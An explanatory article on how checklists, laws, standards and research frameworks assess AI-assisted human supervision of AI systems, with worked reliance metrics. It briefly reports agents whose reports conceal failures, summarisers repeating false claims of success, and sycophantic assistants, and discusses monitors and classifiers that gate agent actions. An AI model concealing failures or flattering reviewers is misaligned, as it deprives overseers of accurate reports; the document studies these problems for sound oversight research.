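# Checklists for judging when AI-mediated supervision becomes unsafe: what they measure, what they miss and whether they work

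## What AI-mediated supervision is and when it becomes unsafe

Human supervision of an AI system means watching what the system does and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this human oversight and defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. These people intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper adds that technology may support them. Increasingly, that technology is itself AI. For example, a radiologist may open a scan on which software has already marked the suspicious regions, and a programmer may read an AI's summary of code that another AI wrote.

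Supervision is AI-mediated when the person responsible for accepting, correcting or rejecting AI work (the reviewer) judges it largely through the output of an AI system (the assistant). The assistant either advises the reviewer or checks work on the reviewer's behalf.

People usually bring in an AI assistant because there is too much to supervise on their own. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as running programs and editing files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that as agents' chains of action grow longer, people cannot approve every step, and it lists AI-assisted oversight alongside approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety argument similarly warn that AI systems may produce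 more output than people can realistically review. They include alert fatigue and time pressure among the predictable ways human oversight fails.

### Where the assistant sits

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer judges an AI's advice directly. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist then interprets the images and decides. Because the scan is on the same screen, the radiologist can verify the advice, which means checking it against evidence other than the AI's own assertion.

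In other cases, an assistant summarises or criticises another AI's work, and the reviewer reads the summary or critique. Mistakes can then enter through either the work or the account of it, and verification takes an extra step because the reviewer has to open the work itself. People often skip that step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its automated tests. It also cites work on agents whose reports conceal failures. A summary can describe such a report accurately and still be wrong about the work.

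An assistant can also select which cases the reviewer sees. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into permitted and blocked) makes most of these decisions, and the user gets a prompt if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may still let some risky actions through.

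OpenAI has used selection on a larger scale. IT Brief UK reported that over five months its monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to human teams. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This gives some reassurance about problems people notice, but it doesn't show how many problems both the employees and the monitor missed, and nobody looks at those under this arrangement.

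### Oversight and control

AI regulation often uses "oversight" and "control" as if they were synonyms. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them and calls both supervision. It defines control as operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a sandbox that blocks an agent from the internet. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one, as in an audit of last month's decisions.

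In Manheim and Homewood's factory example, an automated line makes products and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. Whether the inspection counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the line and the inspector are separate systems, the inspector oversees the line from outside and removes its failures after they occur. If they are one system, the inspection is a control, because the bad product never leaves the building. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision with practical consequences, and ask only that somebody state it. Their own distinction is not entirely clear-cut, since they also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when needed. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for both real-time correction and long-term review, so the word alone does not tell readers whether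 a reviewer can stop an error or only learn of it.

Both kinds of supervision depend on the ability to detect failures, which Manheim and Homewood treat as the one indispensable condition. They also insist that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, because some systems run too fast for a person to react and others produce changes, such as edits to complex software, whose effects even the developers often do not understand. In their view, stating that there is a human in the loop is not enough, and whoever deploys the system has to argue that the particular method of supervision is sufficient for the particular risk.

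### Two kinds of checklist

An organisational checklist is one that an organisation fills in about its own oversight arrangements. A recent example is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Institutions use it to assess how mature their measures are, from training to audits. The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance assessment.

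A reviewer's checklist is one the reviewer follows while judging a single case. For example, a claims officer might have to write down a provisional decision before opening the AI's recommendation, then find one document that supports the recommendation and look for one that contradicts it. Writing the decision down first is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes the reviewer think before accepting advice. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the analysis from which the later checklist was developed, describes a similar measure called "awareness checkpoints", which are short prompts or simulated anomalies placed in an operator's workflow to bring their attention back.

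Evidence about organisational checklists does not carry over to checklists of steps for individual reviewers, or vice versa. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors had formal authority to override it, but EDPS recounts that they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An organisation could truthfully have ticked a checklist item on override authority, but that would not have shown how often advisors caught wrong classifications. Similarly, a trial might find that reviewers catch more errors when they record their own answer first. That would support the step, but it would not show that reviewers in an organisation with a well-completed self-assessment take it or have time to.

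### How reviewers and assistants go wrong

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. In a 2023 study that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong. Underreliance is the opposite fault, rejecting output that is right. A reviewer relies on AI appropriately by telling right advice from wrong and accepting or rejecting it accordingly, so distrusting all of it does not qualify.

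Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, is one explanation for overreliance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptured knee ligaments from MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. The crossover design helps with this attribution because each clinician works both with and without AI, so their unaided readings can serve as a baseline. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer who agrees with a wrong recommendation deferred to it or made the same mistake independently.

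Sycophancy is a fault of the assistant, which fits its answers to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. For example, a reviewer may write "this contract looks fine to me, can you confirm?" and get a confirmation that the assistant would have withheld if asked neutrally. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred and trusted those models more. User satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that an assistant is helping anyone supervise.

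False confidence is certainty, expressed by an AI or felt by its reviewer, that exceeds how often they are right. For example, an assistant is falsely confident if it labels a hundred findings "95% certain" and only 70 are correct. A neat explanation can make reviewers falsely confident too. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The reported result concerns the clinicians' choices, and EDPS's account of what they felt is its own interpretation.

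Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and the observed share of its answers that are correct. If a system marks 100 answers as 80% certain and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless to a reviewer looking for errors. If a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, and scores every one at 95%, its calibration is perfect, but the faulty outputs have the same score as the rest.

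The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, and the detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches. The override rate is easy to collect but can be misread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so they reject about 3%. Their detection rate would be 100% if the rejected prompts were exactly the dangerous ones, but only about 3% if they rejected prompts at random. Anthropic takes the figure as a hint that approval has become habitual, while granting that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which outputs were faulty. One way to know is to plant seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real cases. Airport security does this by inserting fictional threat items into X-ray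 images at unpredictable moments.

### Two tests of "unsafe"

There is no agreed numerical threshold at which supervision of this sort becomes unsafe. Manheim and Homewood call the development of metrics for meaningful oversight rudimentary, and Gaube and colleagues find compliance criteria hard to turn into anything testable. The definition used here is therefore a working one, and others would be defensible. AI-mediated supervision is unsafe if it fails either of two tests. It fails the tolerance test if more serious errors pass than the task tolerates, and it fails the comparison test if more serious errors pass than would pass without the assistant. Both ideas appear in Gaube and colleagues' account, where oversight must mitigate risk "sufficiently" and its effectiveness lies in reducing harm.

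Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain a serious fault. A reviewer who reads them all alone catches 30 of the faulty outputs, so 20 pass. The reviewer then gets an assistant that flags 40 of the 50, and starts reading only the flagged outputs. The reviewer catches 36 of those 40. Fourteen faulty outputs now pass, because the assistant missed ten and the reviewer accepted four that it had flagged.

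Fourteen is fewer than 20, so the arrangement meets the comparison test. Whether it meets the tolerance test depends on the task. An organisation sorting customer complaints might accept 15 serious errors per 1,000, in which case the assistant has made inadequate supervision adequate. If a hospital can accept only five, its supervision is unsafe with or without the assistant.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple metric when nothing better exists. If coverage means the share of faulty outputs that reach the reviewer (one reasonable reading), and the reviewer fixes every fault found, the lone reviewer scores 1 × 0.6 × 1, or 60%. With the assistant, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1, or 72%. The separate factors show where faulty outputs are missed. A reviewer's checklist can at best catch the four that the reviewer saw and accepted, because the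 other ten never reach the reviewer.

The total also doesn't show which errors the reviewer catches. At the old detection rate of 60%, the reviewer working alone would have caught about six of those ten unflagged errors. With the assistant, the reviewer misses these six but catches more than six others that they would have missed alone. If the six are the most serious of the 50, weighting errors by harm could show that the reviewer did better alone.

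Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that the comparison test can fail in practice even when overall results look respectable. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant questions, with and without AI help, and took the most common answer of three raters. Overall accuracy barely changed. It was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% when raters saw three candidate answers with short reasons, and 64.5% when the AI broke the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Raters improved on the questions that the comparison model got right, but they got worse on those it got wrong, where a correction would have been useful. On those questions, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the partly completed tasks.

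One of Shi and colleagues' datasets comes close to actual supervision, because raters had to recognise unsafe plans by an agent. On the detailed unsafe plans, raters were 89.7% accurate without assistance and 81.2% or 84.9% accurate with it, depending on the kind of assistance. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the assistance caused the drop. Their comparison model's answers also came from separate runs, so they did not always match the advice a given rater had seen.

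*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This doesn't show that AI assistance fails the comparison test, because the test compares the combination only with the unaided reviewer. A combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than that reviewer.

One weakness of the test is its baseline. The example assumed a lone reviewer with time for all 1,000 outputs. If that reviewer has time for only 200, picked at random, they will see about ten faulty outputs and catch six, so 44 faulty outputs will pass. An assistant could be quite poor and still improve on that baseline. When there are too many outputs for full human review, the comparison test is therefore very easy to meet, and the verdict depends almost entirely on how many serious errors the task can tolerate.

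## What official checklists and research frameworks ask for

The EDPS checklist has about 40 statements under 15 headings, and an institution ticks each one that is true. Some could be true before anyone has reviewed a case, such as that the institution has a documented governance framework for human oversight. Others depend on daily work, such as that the institution records and analyses all overrides. The checklist does not specify how many serious errors are acceptable in a task.

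What a tick shows therefore depends on the kind of item. Items cover four things: arrangements (roles, training and authority), working conditions (reviewers' time, workload and interface), behaviour (what reviewers do with AI output, such as how often they override or verify it) and results (errors caught and harm avoided). Only items about results bear directly on the tolerance and comparison tests. The others are at best reasons to expect good results.

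Sorted this way, about half of the EDPS items concern arrangements, about a quarter concern working conditions, and the remaining ten or so concern behaviour and results. A few items could fit into more than one group.

### The EDPS checklist item by item

The items on arrangements call for mandatory training on what the system can and cannot do. This training must address automation bias and include exercises built from the system's known failures. After a failure, the institution should look for the root cause. It should re-examine the oversight procedure whenever it updates the system, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Task descriptions should state that operators may override the system, and operators should be able to halt it without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. An institution that followed these last two items would be unlikely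 to have managers who forbid overrides, as some did in the Polish employment services.

For working conditions, the checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and override buttons that are easy to reach. It also calls for "cool-down" periods for operators who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The institution sets the workload limit, so a limit of 400 cases in an eight-hour shift would satisfy the item. That leaves 72 seconds per case, which may be enough to check that a form is signed but is far too little for a disputed benefits claim.

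The checklist also calls for the system to display confidence scores with its outputs. A footnote defines such a score as a measure of how certain a prediction is, but no item covers whether anyone has checked the scores' calibration. An institution can therefore satisfy this item with scores that mislead reviewers. Another item calls for a formal procedure to resolve disagreements between a person and a "high-confidence" system, including a tie-breaker and, if necessary, escalation to senior management. This may prevent careless overrides, but if nobody has checked the scores, it also makes overriding the system most laborious when it is falsely confident.

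Several items on behaviour check whether the institution documents how often operators agree with one another, measures their average reaction time and audits its decision logs. No item checks whether reviewers verify outputs before accepting them. One calls for proof that every decision is traceable to its grounds, which makes verification possible. Logs of what reviewers opened would help to show whether they verify outputs, but the checklist does not specifically call for these.

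For log audits, the checklist suggests a defined sampling rate and gives 10% as an example. In the earlier illustration, 14 of 1,000 outputs contained serious errors that the reviewer missed. A random 10% sample would contain one or two of these on average, with nearly a one-in-four chance of containing none.

The 2025 EDPS analysis raises other limits of sampling. Auditors see decisions only after they have taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The advice about risk is sensible, but auditors who select cases by low confidence alone will tend to miss outputs that are confident but wrong, which are also the ones reviewers may be most inclined to accept. Sampling some cases at random from every confidence level would avoid this.

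The items on results come closest to measuring safety. The checklist asks for key performance indicators for oversight and gives two examples, the error detection rate and override frequency. Since these are only examples, an institution can satisfy the item by tracking override frequency alone. Another item asks the institution to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions but specifies no method.

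Two further items could supply the missing data. One is that the institution should regularly inject "red team" anomalies, or seeded errors, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, but only when this neither harms operators' performance nor affects individuals. The other is that it should periodically test operators without the system.

Suppose operators catch 13 of 20 injected anomalies with the system's help and 15 of 20 comparable ones without it. The institution could compare the first figure, 65%, with the lowest rate its task can tolerate. With so few cases, the gap between 65% and 75% is too small to settle the comparison test, but it would be a good reason to run a larger trial. The checklist does not connect unaided testing and anomaly injections in this way. It lists the first as a measure against blind trust and the second as an aid to vigilance, and it specifies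 no consequence for a poor score on either.

The EDPS checklist has no pass marks, weights or total score, which is consistent with its disclaimer that it is not a formal compliance assessment. An institution with 35 ticks is not necessarily safer than one with 25, because the first may have skipped the anomaly injections and every other item that would reveal missed errors.

The disclaimer also contains the closest thing to a stopping rule. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, EDPS considers it deficient and says institutions should not put it into production until they have properly mitigated the risks. It does not define "frequent". A low override rate is easy to misread, and under this rule a high one is ambiguous too, because it may reflect a bad system or vigilant reviewers.

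The 2025 analysis cites VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS says that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether the officers were using their own judgment. Like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, the 95% figure is not enough on its own to determine this.

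### Recommendations that the checklist left out

The checklist omits two recommendations from the 2025 analysis that are important for AI-mediated supervision. The first is a form of cognitive forcing, in which operators may record their own decision before they see the system's, at least in tasks that are not time-sensitive. EDPS expects this to help detect automation bias, since the organisation can see how often operators abandon a correct first answer, and adds that showing the output later can reduce the bias. It also wants auditors to examine which order works better, but the checklist has no item on order.

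The checklist's second omission is AI that helps to check other AI. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Johann Laux, the 2025 analysis says that institutions should disclose whether human oversight relies on AI and, if so, with what data and methods. They should also share the results of empirical tests of how well the oversight performs. One checklist item even invites the use of AI in oversight without mentioning it, by asking that users get plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision. If a language model writes these summaries, the institution can tick the box, but reviewers then face a second source of error that the self-assessment doesn't record.

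The same gap weakens the "four eyes" item, under which more than one user should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. The 2025 analysis describes two versions. In the sequential version, a second operator reviews the first one's decision. In the parallel version, both assess the case without knowing what the other decided. If each of two parallel reviewers catches 60% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But if both read the same AI summary, their misses will be related, because an error the summary hides may escape both of them even if they work separately.

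### Laws and standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to VDE, a German technology association, the article also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, implement the oversight measures, ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

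The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Most of these duties concern how oversight is arranged. A deployer can meet a requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias by training them, but awareness does not show that they catch more errors. A draft European standard on human oversight may go further. The German standards institute's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other clauses in the contents list cover overload, the time available to react, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising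 faces in a crowd, the draft has clauses on technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and on keeping manual reviewers independent.

The wording may still change, since DIN lists the public enquiry as open until 7 October 2026. DIN describes the standard as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If a vendor tests for automation bias with its own participants and under its own conditions, the result may not be a good guide to how a hospital's staff will perform at the end of a long shift.

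The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, adopted in Slovenia as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), specifies requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies and processes. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can use the standard, whatever its size. A certificate is mainly evidence about those policies and processes. ISO/IEC's guidance devoted to human oversight, *Information technology* (2025), is still a draft, numbered 42105, and was open for public comment until February 2026.

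The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists overreliance and automation bias among the risks that arise from how people and AI systems work together. It lists confidently stated falsehoods, which it calls confabulation, as a separate risk.

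UK data protection law uses human involvement differently, to decide whether special rules apply at all. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. The law firm Wiggin explains that a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The legal directory Chambers says that, for employers, meaningful involvement has to be active and genuine, and the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

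This test is stricter than just requiring a human to be present, but it still does not measure how many errors that human catches. A recruiter who carefully reads every application, has full authority and misses four in ten of the AI's mistakes would presumably count as meaningfully involved. Organisations also have a reason to overstate the involvement, because special rules apply if it is not meaningful. The draft impact assessment for the guidance (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final guidance in summer 2026.

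EDPS's 2025 analysis proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding autonomously, even though a person formally decides. EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that used an algorithm to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the algorithm. EDPS does not specify how much reliance counts as heavy.

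### Verification without a definition

Official guidance on AI scribes relies heavily on verification but does not agree on what verification is. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents relevant to this practice. Thirteen deal with AI scribes directly, and the other 61 cover related subjects such as medical devices and public-sector AI.

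The 13 direct documents agree most strongly that the AI's text remains a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. Atiku calls this the "drafting fiction", meaning a legal fiction rather than a lie. It lets patients, hospitals and regulators treat the text as provisional until the clinician's approval turns it into a medical record.

The documents differ on what the clinician should do before approving AI-generated text. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner requires the clinician to review the text before it enters the record, and also asks for software that flags unreviewed text and prevents its disclosure. Manitoba's medical regulator tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI content. The documents also warn about different errors. An Australian safety body mentions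 invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and confusion between "medication" and "mediation", while a Welsh health board warns about "does" turning into "does not".

Atiku points out that these standards do not say whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript, the audio, other fields in the record or the patient's own confirmation. The choice makes a large difference if, for example, a patient says that she does not take blood thinners and the scribe drops the "not". A clinician who checks from memory at the end of a full clinic may well miss the error. Checking against the transcript helps if the error arose in the summary, but the transcript is also AI output, and if the word is missing there too, the note will match it. Listening to the audio or asking the patient would reveal the mistake.

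Privacy rules can remove that evidence. NHS Scotland wants scribes to delete patient data from consultations automatically unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it. That may prevent anyone from checking a suspect note against the recording later. None of the direct documents that Atiku discusses resolves this conflict between deleting recordings and auditing notes.

Few of the direct documents state how long a careful review should take or how clinics should protect that time. They also do not consistently specify which errors in notes to count or how much deterioration should lead to escalation. A health technology centre in south-west England found errors in summaries from every scribe it tested. It also observed that the scribes' accuracy changed over time because suppliers regularly updated the underlying algorithms. A clinician who has learned where one version goes wrong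 may therefore look in the wrong places after an update. EDPS's item on re-examining oversight after each change would help if the hospital knows about the change.

Atiku's analysis shows what documents require, not how well clinicians check notes. He coded the documents alone, and his search closed on 10 May 2026. He excluded professional bodies such as the British Medical Association because they have no regulatory authority, although they might well publish the practical advice that the official documents lack. He did re-audit his coding against the source texts. He removed nearly half of his initial findings that a document addressed a given subject (344 of 714), because the passage turned out to be a heading, a general principle or something else that did not meet his definition. So many removals are a good reason to be wary of any comparison that counts keywords.

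### Conditions and layers in the research frameworks

According to the EDPS, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions that oversight must meet to succeed. The system must give operators a way to intervene. Operators must have access to the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions. They need enough agency to actually override a decision when appropriate. They also need "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to reduce the risks and take the interests of those affected into account.

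The last condition is the hardest to turn into a checklist item. EDPS illustrates it with Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data between 2016 and 2019, and often issued debt notices without adequate human oversight. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. A productivity target can undermine oversight even when reviewers have authority, information and ethics training. EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions, some with an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they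 tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

These conditions are necessary, but nobody claims they are sufficient. A well-informed and well-meaning reviewer with full authority can still miss a subtle error.

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions with a framework that divides an organisation's use of AI into two layers. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer has the same kinds of parts, but its purpose is to supervise the task layer. For head CT scans, the task layer includes the haemorrhage tool and the radiologist who reads the scan. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy, and possibly software that flags likely misdiagnoses. One person can hold several of these roles, so a radiologist who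 uses the tool and corrects its mistakes belongs to both layers.

The framework then distinguishes three levels of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when the radiologist corrects an AI-written report before it affects the patient. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases, and may lead to retraining the model or redesigning the work. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. The levels matter for AI-mediated supervision because some failures show up only across many cases. For example, a radiologist may reasonably accept each of 50 reports, while the safety officer notices that the tool has found no haemorrhages in older patients for a month.

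Overseers at every level monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary. Their next round of monitoring includes the effects of any intervention. In the CT example, the radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it could harm the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. If similar false alarms keep appearing, a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain patient groups.

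Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers are able and willing to act, and that a suitable action is feasible in the time available. These conditions help diagnose why an error was missed. For example, if an AI summary leaves out a failed test, a reviewer who saw only the summary did not have the relevant information, so telling them to pay more attention would not help.

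Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims, in order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, in which they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The third is synergy, in which they rely on the AI appropriately enough that the two together do better than either alone. Only this third aim fully accounts for underreliance.

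Gaube and colleagues turn the framework into a documentation template. Whoever fills it in describes the task layer first, then the oversight layer and each step of the loop, separately for the real-time, systemic and compliance levels where relevant. The template covers all four kinds of item, with questions about authority and competence, resource limits, how overseers interpret signals and record their reasons, and measurable outcomes such as reduced error rates.

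The template has a field that fills a gap in the EDPS checklist: the failure modes of any technology that supports oversight, meaning the conditions under which it might fail. An organisation that uses an AI summariser to supervise an AI agent would have to write down, for example, that the summariser repeats the agent's false claims of success. The template does not require a failure rate, so the organisation could complete the field without knowing whether this happens in one summary in a thousand or one in ten.

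Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a real weakness, which was that two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might leave the work to the other. That would undermine the four-eyes principle, which depends on a second person adding a check.

The four cases show that people can complete the template and that it prompts useful questions, but not that it makes oversight more effective. The template's developers applied it themselves and refined it through case studies, so the cases were not an independent test. They report no error counts from before and after its use, and no comparison with organisations that did not use it. They also found that detailed answers need people with task experience, technical knowledge and expertise in governance and ethics,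 which a small organisation may not have.

### How the documents compare

The table compares the two EDPS documents and the Gaube template with the draft European standard, for which it gives the relevant clause headings. Sycophancy is the topic they most consistently leave out. This may be partly because the documents mainly cover systems that issue a score, a classification or a recommendation. Such systems usually have no access to the reviewer's opinion, so they cannot adapt to it. A conversational assistant often has that access, because reviewers tend to reveal what they think when they ask a question.

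| Criterion | EDPS checklist (2026) | EDPS analysis (2025) | Gaube and colleagues' template | Draft European standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Override frequency, training on automation bias and tests without the system | Audits of how far operators depend on outputs; operators may decide before seeing the AI's answer | Appropriate reliance is the most demanding aim, but has no field of its own | Clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it |
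| Verification | Decisions must be traceable to their grounds; no item on whether reviewers check them | Operators need time and information to evaluate outputs; a second person reviews critical decisions | Asks how overseers interpret the signals they receive | Clauses on interpreting outputs and on reviewing biometric identifications |
| Calibration | Displayed confidence scores, with no check of their accuracy | Recommends confidence scores | Framework lists "valid" confidence estimates as useful information, without a test of validity | No clause heading |
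| Sycophancy | No item | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | No clause heading |
| Failure of the assistant | No item | Disclosure of whether oversight relies on AI, and with what data and methods | Asks for the failure modes of oversight technology | No clause heading |
| Numerical threshold | None; the 10% sampling rate is only an example | None; calls for standard metrics | Organisations supply their own decision thresholds | A clause on limits to residual risk |

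## How studies measure reliance and verification

The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how often reviewers override the AI, but this does not show what they would have decided without the AI. Most experiments on AI advice measure this by having participants answer each question twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice.

### Answers before and after advice

Studies usually use the judge-advisor design, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the design to research on how people take advice from one another, and date the surge of studies with an AI advisor to around 2020.

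He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for two simple measures:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

Switch fraction = answers that the person changes to match the AI's ÷ first answers that differ from the AI's

The agreement fraction is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness. A reviewer and an AI that make similar judgements will often agree even if the reviewer ignores the advice. The switch fraction avoids this problem because its denominator includes only disagreements.

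If the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |AI's answer − first answer|

Suppose a claims officer values a damaged roof at £10,000, sees the AI's estimate of £14,000 and settles on £13,000. The officer has moved £3,000 of the £4,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. The weight is undefined if the officer's first estimate equals the AI's, because the formula would divide by zero.

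None of these measures takes account of whether the AI was right. If the repair really costs £10,000, the officer's 0.75 represents a £3,000 mistake. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do take account of it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which amount to the following:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases in which the person is wrong at first and the AI is right

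Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never changes an answer has the reverse. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore give a perfect score to a person who isn't judging the advice at all.

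### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a reviewer decides whether each of 100 claims is valid, then sees the AI's verdict and decides again. The reviewer's first answer and the AI's verdict are both right in 55 cases and both wrong in eight, and the reviewer keeps the first answer in all of these. In 25 cases the reviewer is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the reviewer switches in 20 of them. In the other 12 the reviewer is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the reviewer keeps the first answer in three.

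| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's accuracy before advice | (55 + 12) ÷ 100 | 67% |
| Reviewer's accuracy after advice | (55 + 20 + 3) ÷ 100 | 78% |
| AI's accuracy alone | (55 + 25) ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Agreement fraction | (55 + 8 + 20 + 9) ÷ 100 | 92% |
| Switch fraction | (20 + 9) ÷ (25 + 12) | 78% |
| RAIR | 20 ÷ 25 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 3 ÷ 12 | 0.25 |

With the advice, accuracy rises by 11 points. If all the errors are equally serious, the arrangement also passes the comparison test, because 22 errors get through rather than 33. But the reviewer gives up nine of 12 correct answers. The AI alone would have done slightly better, because the reviewer corrects three of its mistakes but changes five of its correct answers to wrong ones.

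The reviewer also barely distinguishes good advice from bad. When the reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time if it is right and 75% of the time if it is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the first rate by the second to get an "appropriate reliance ratio", which here is 1.07. A ratio of 1 means that the person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

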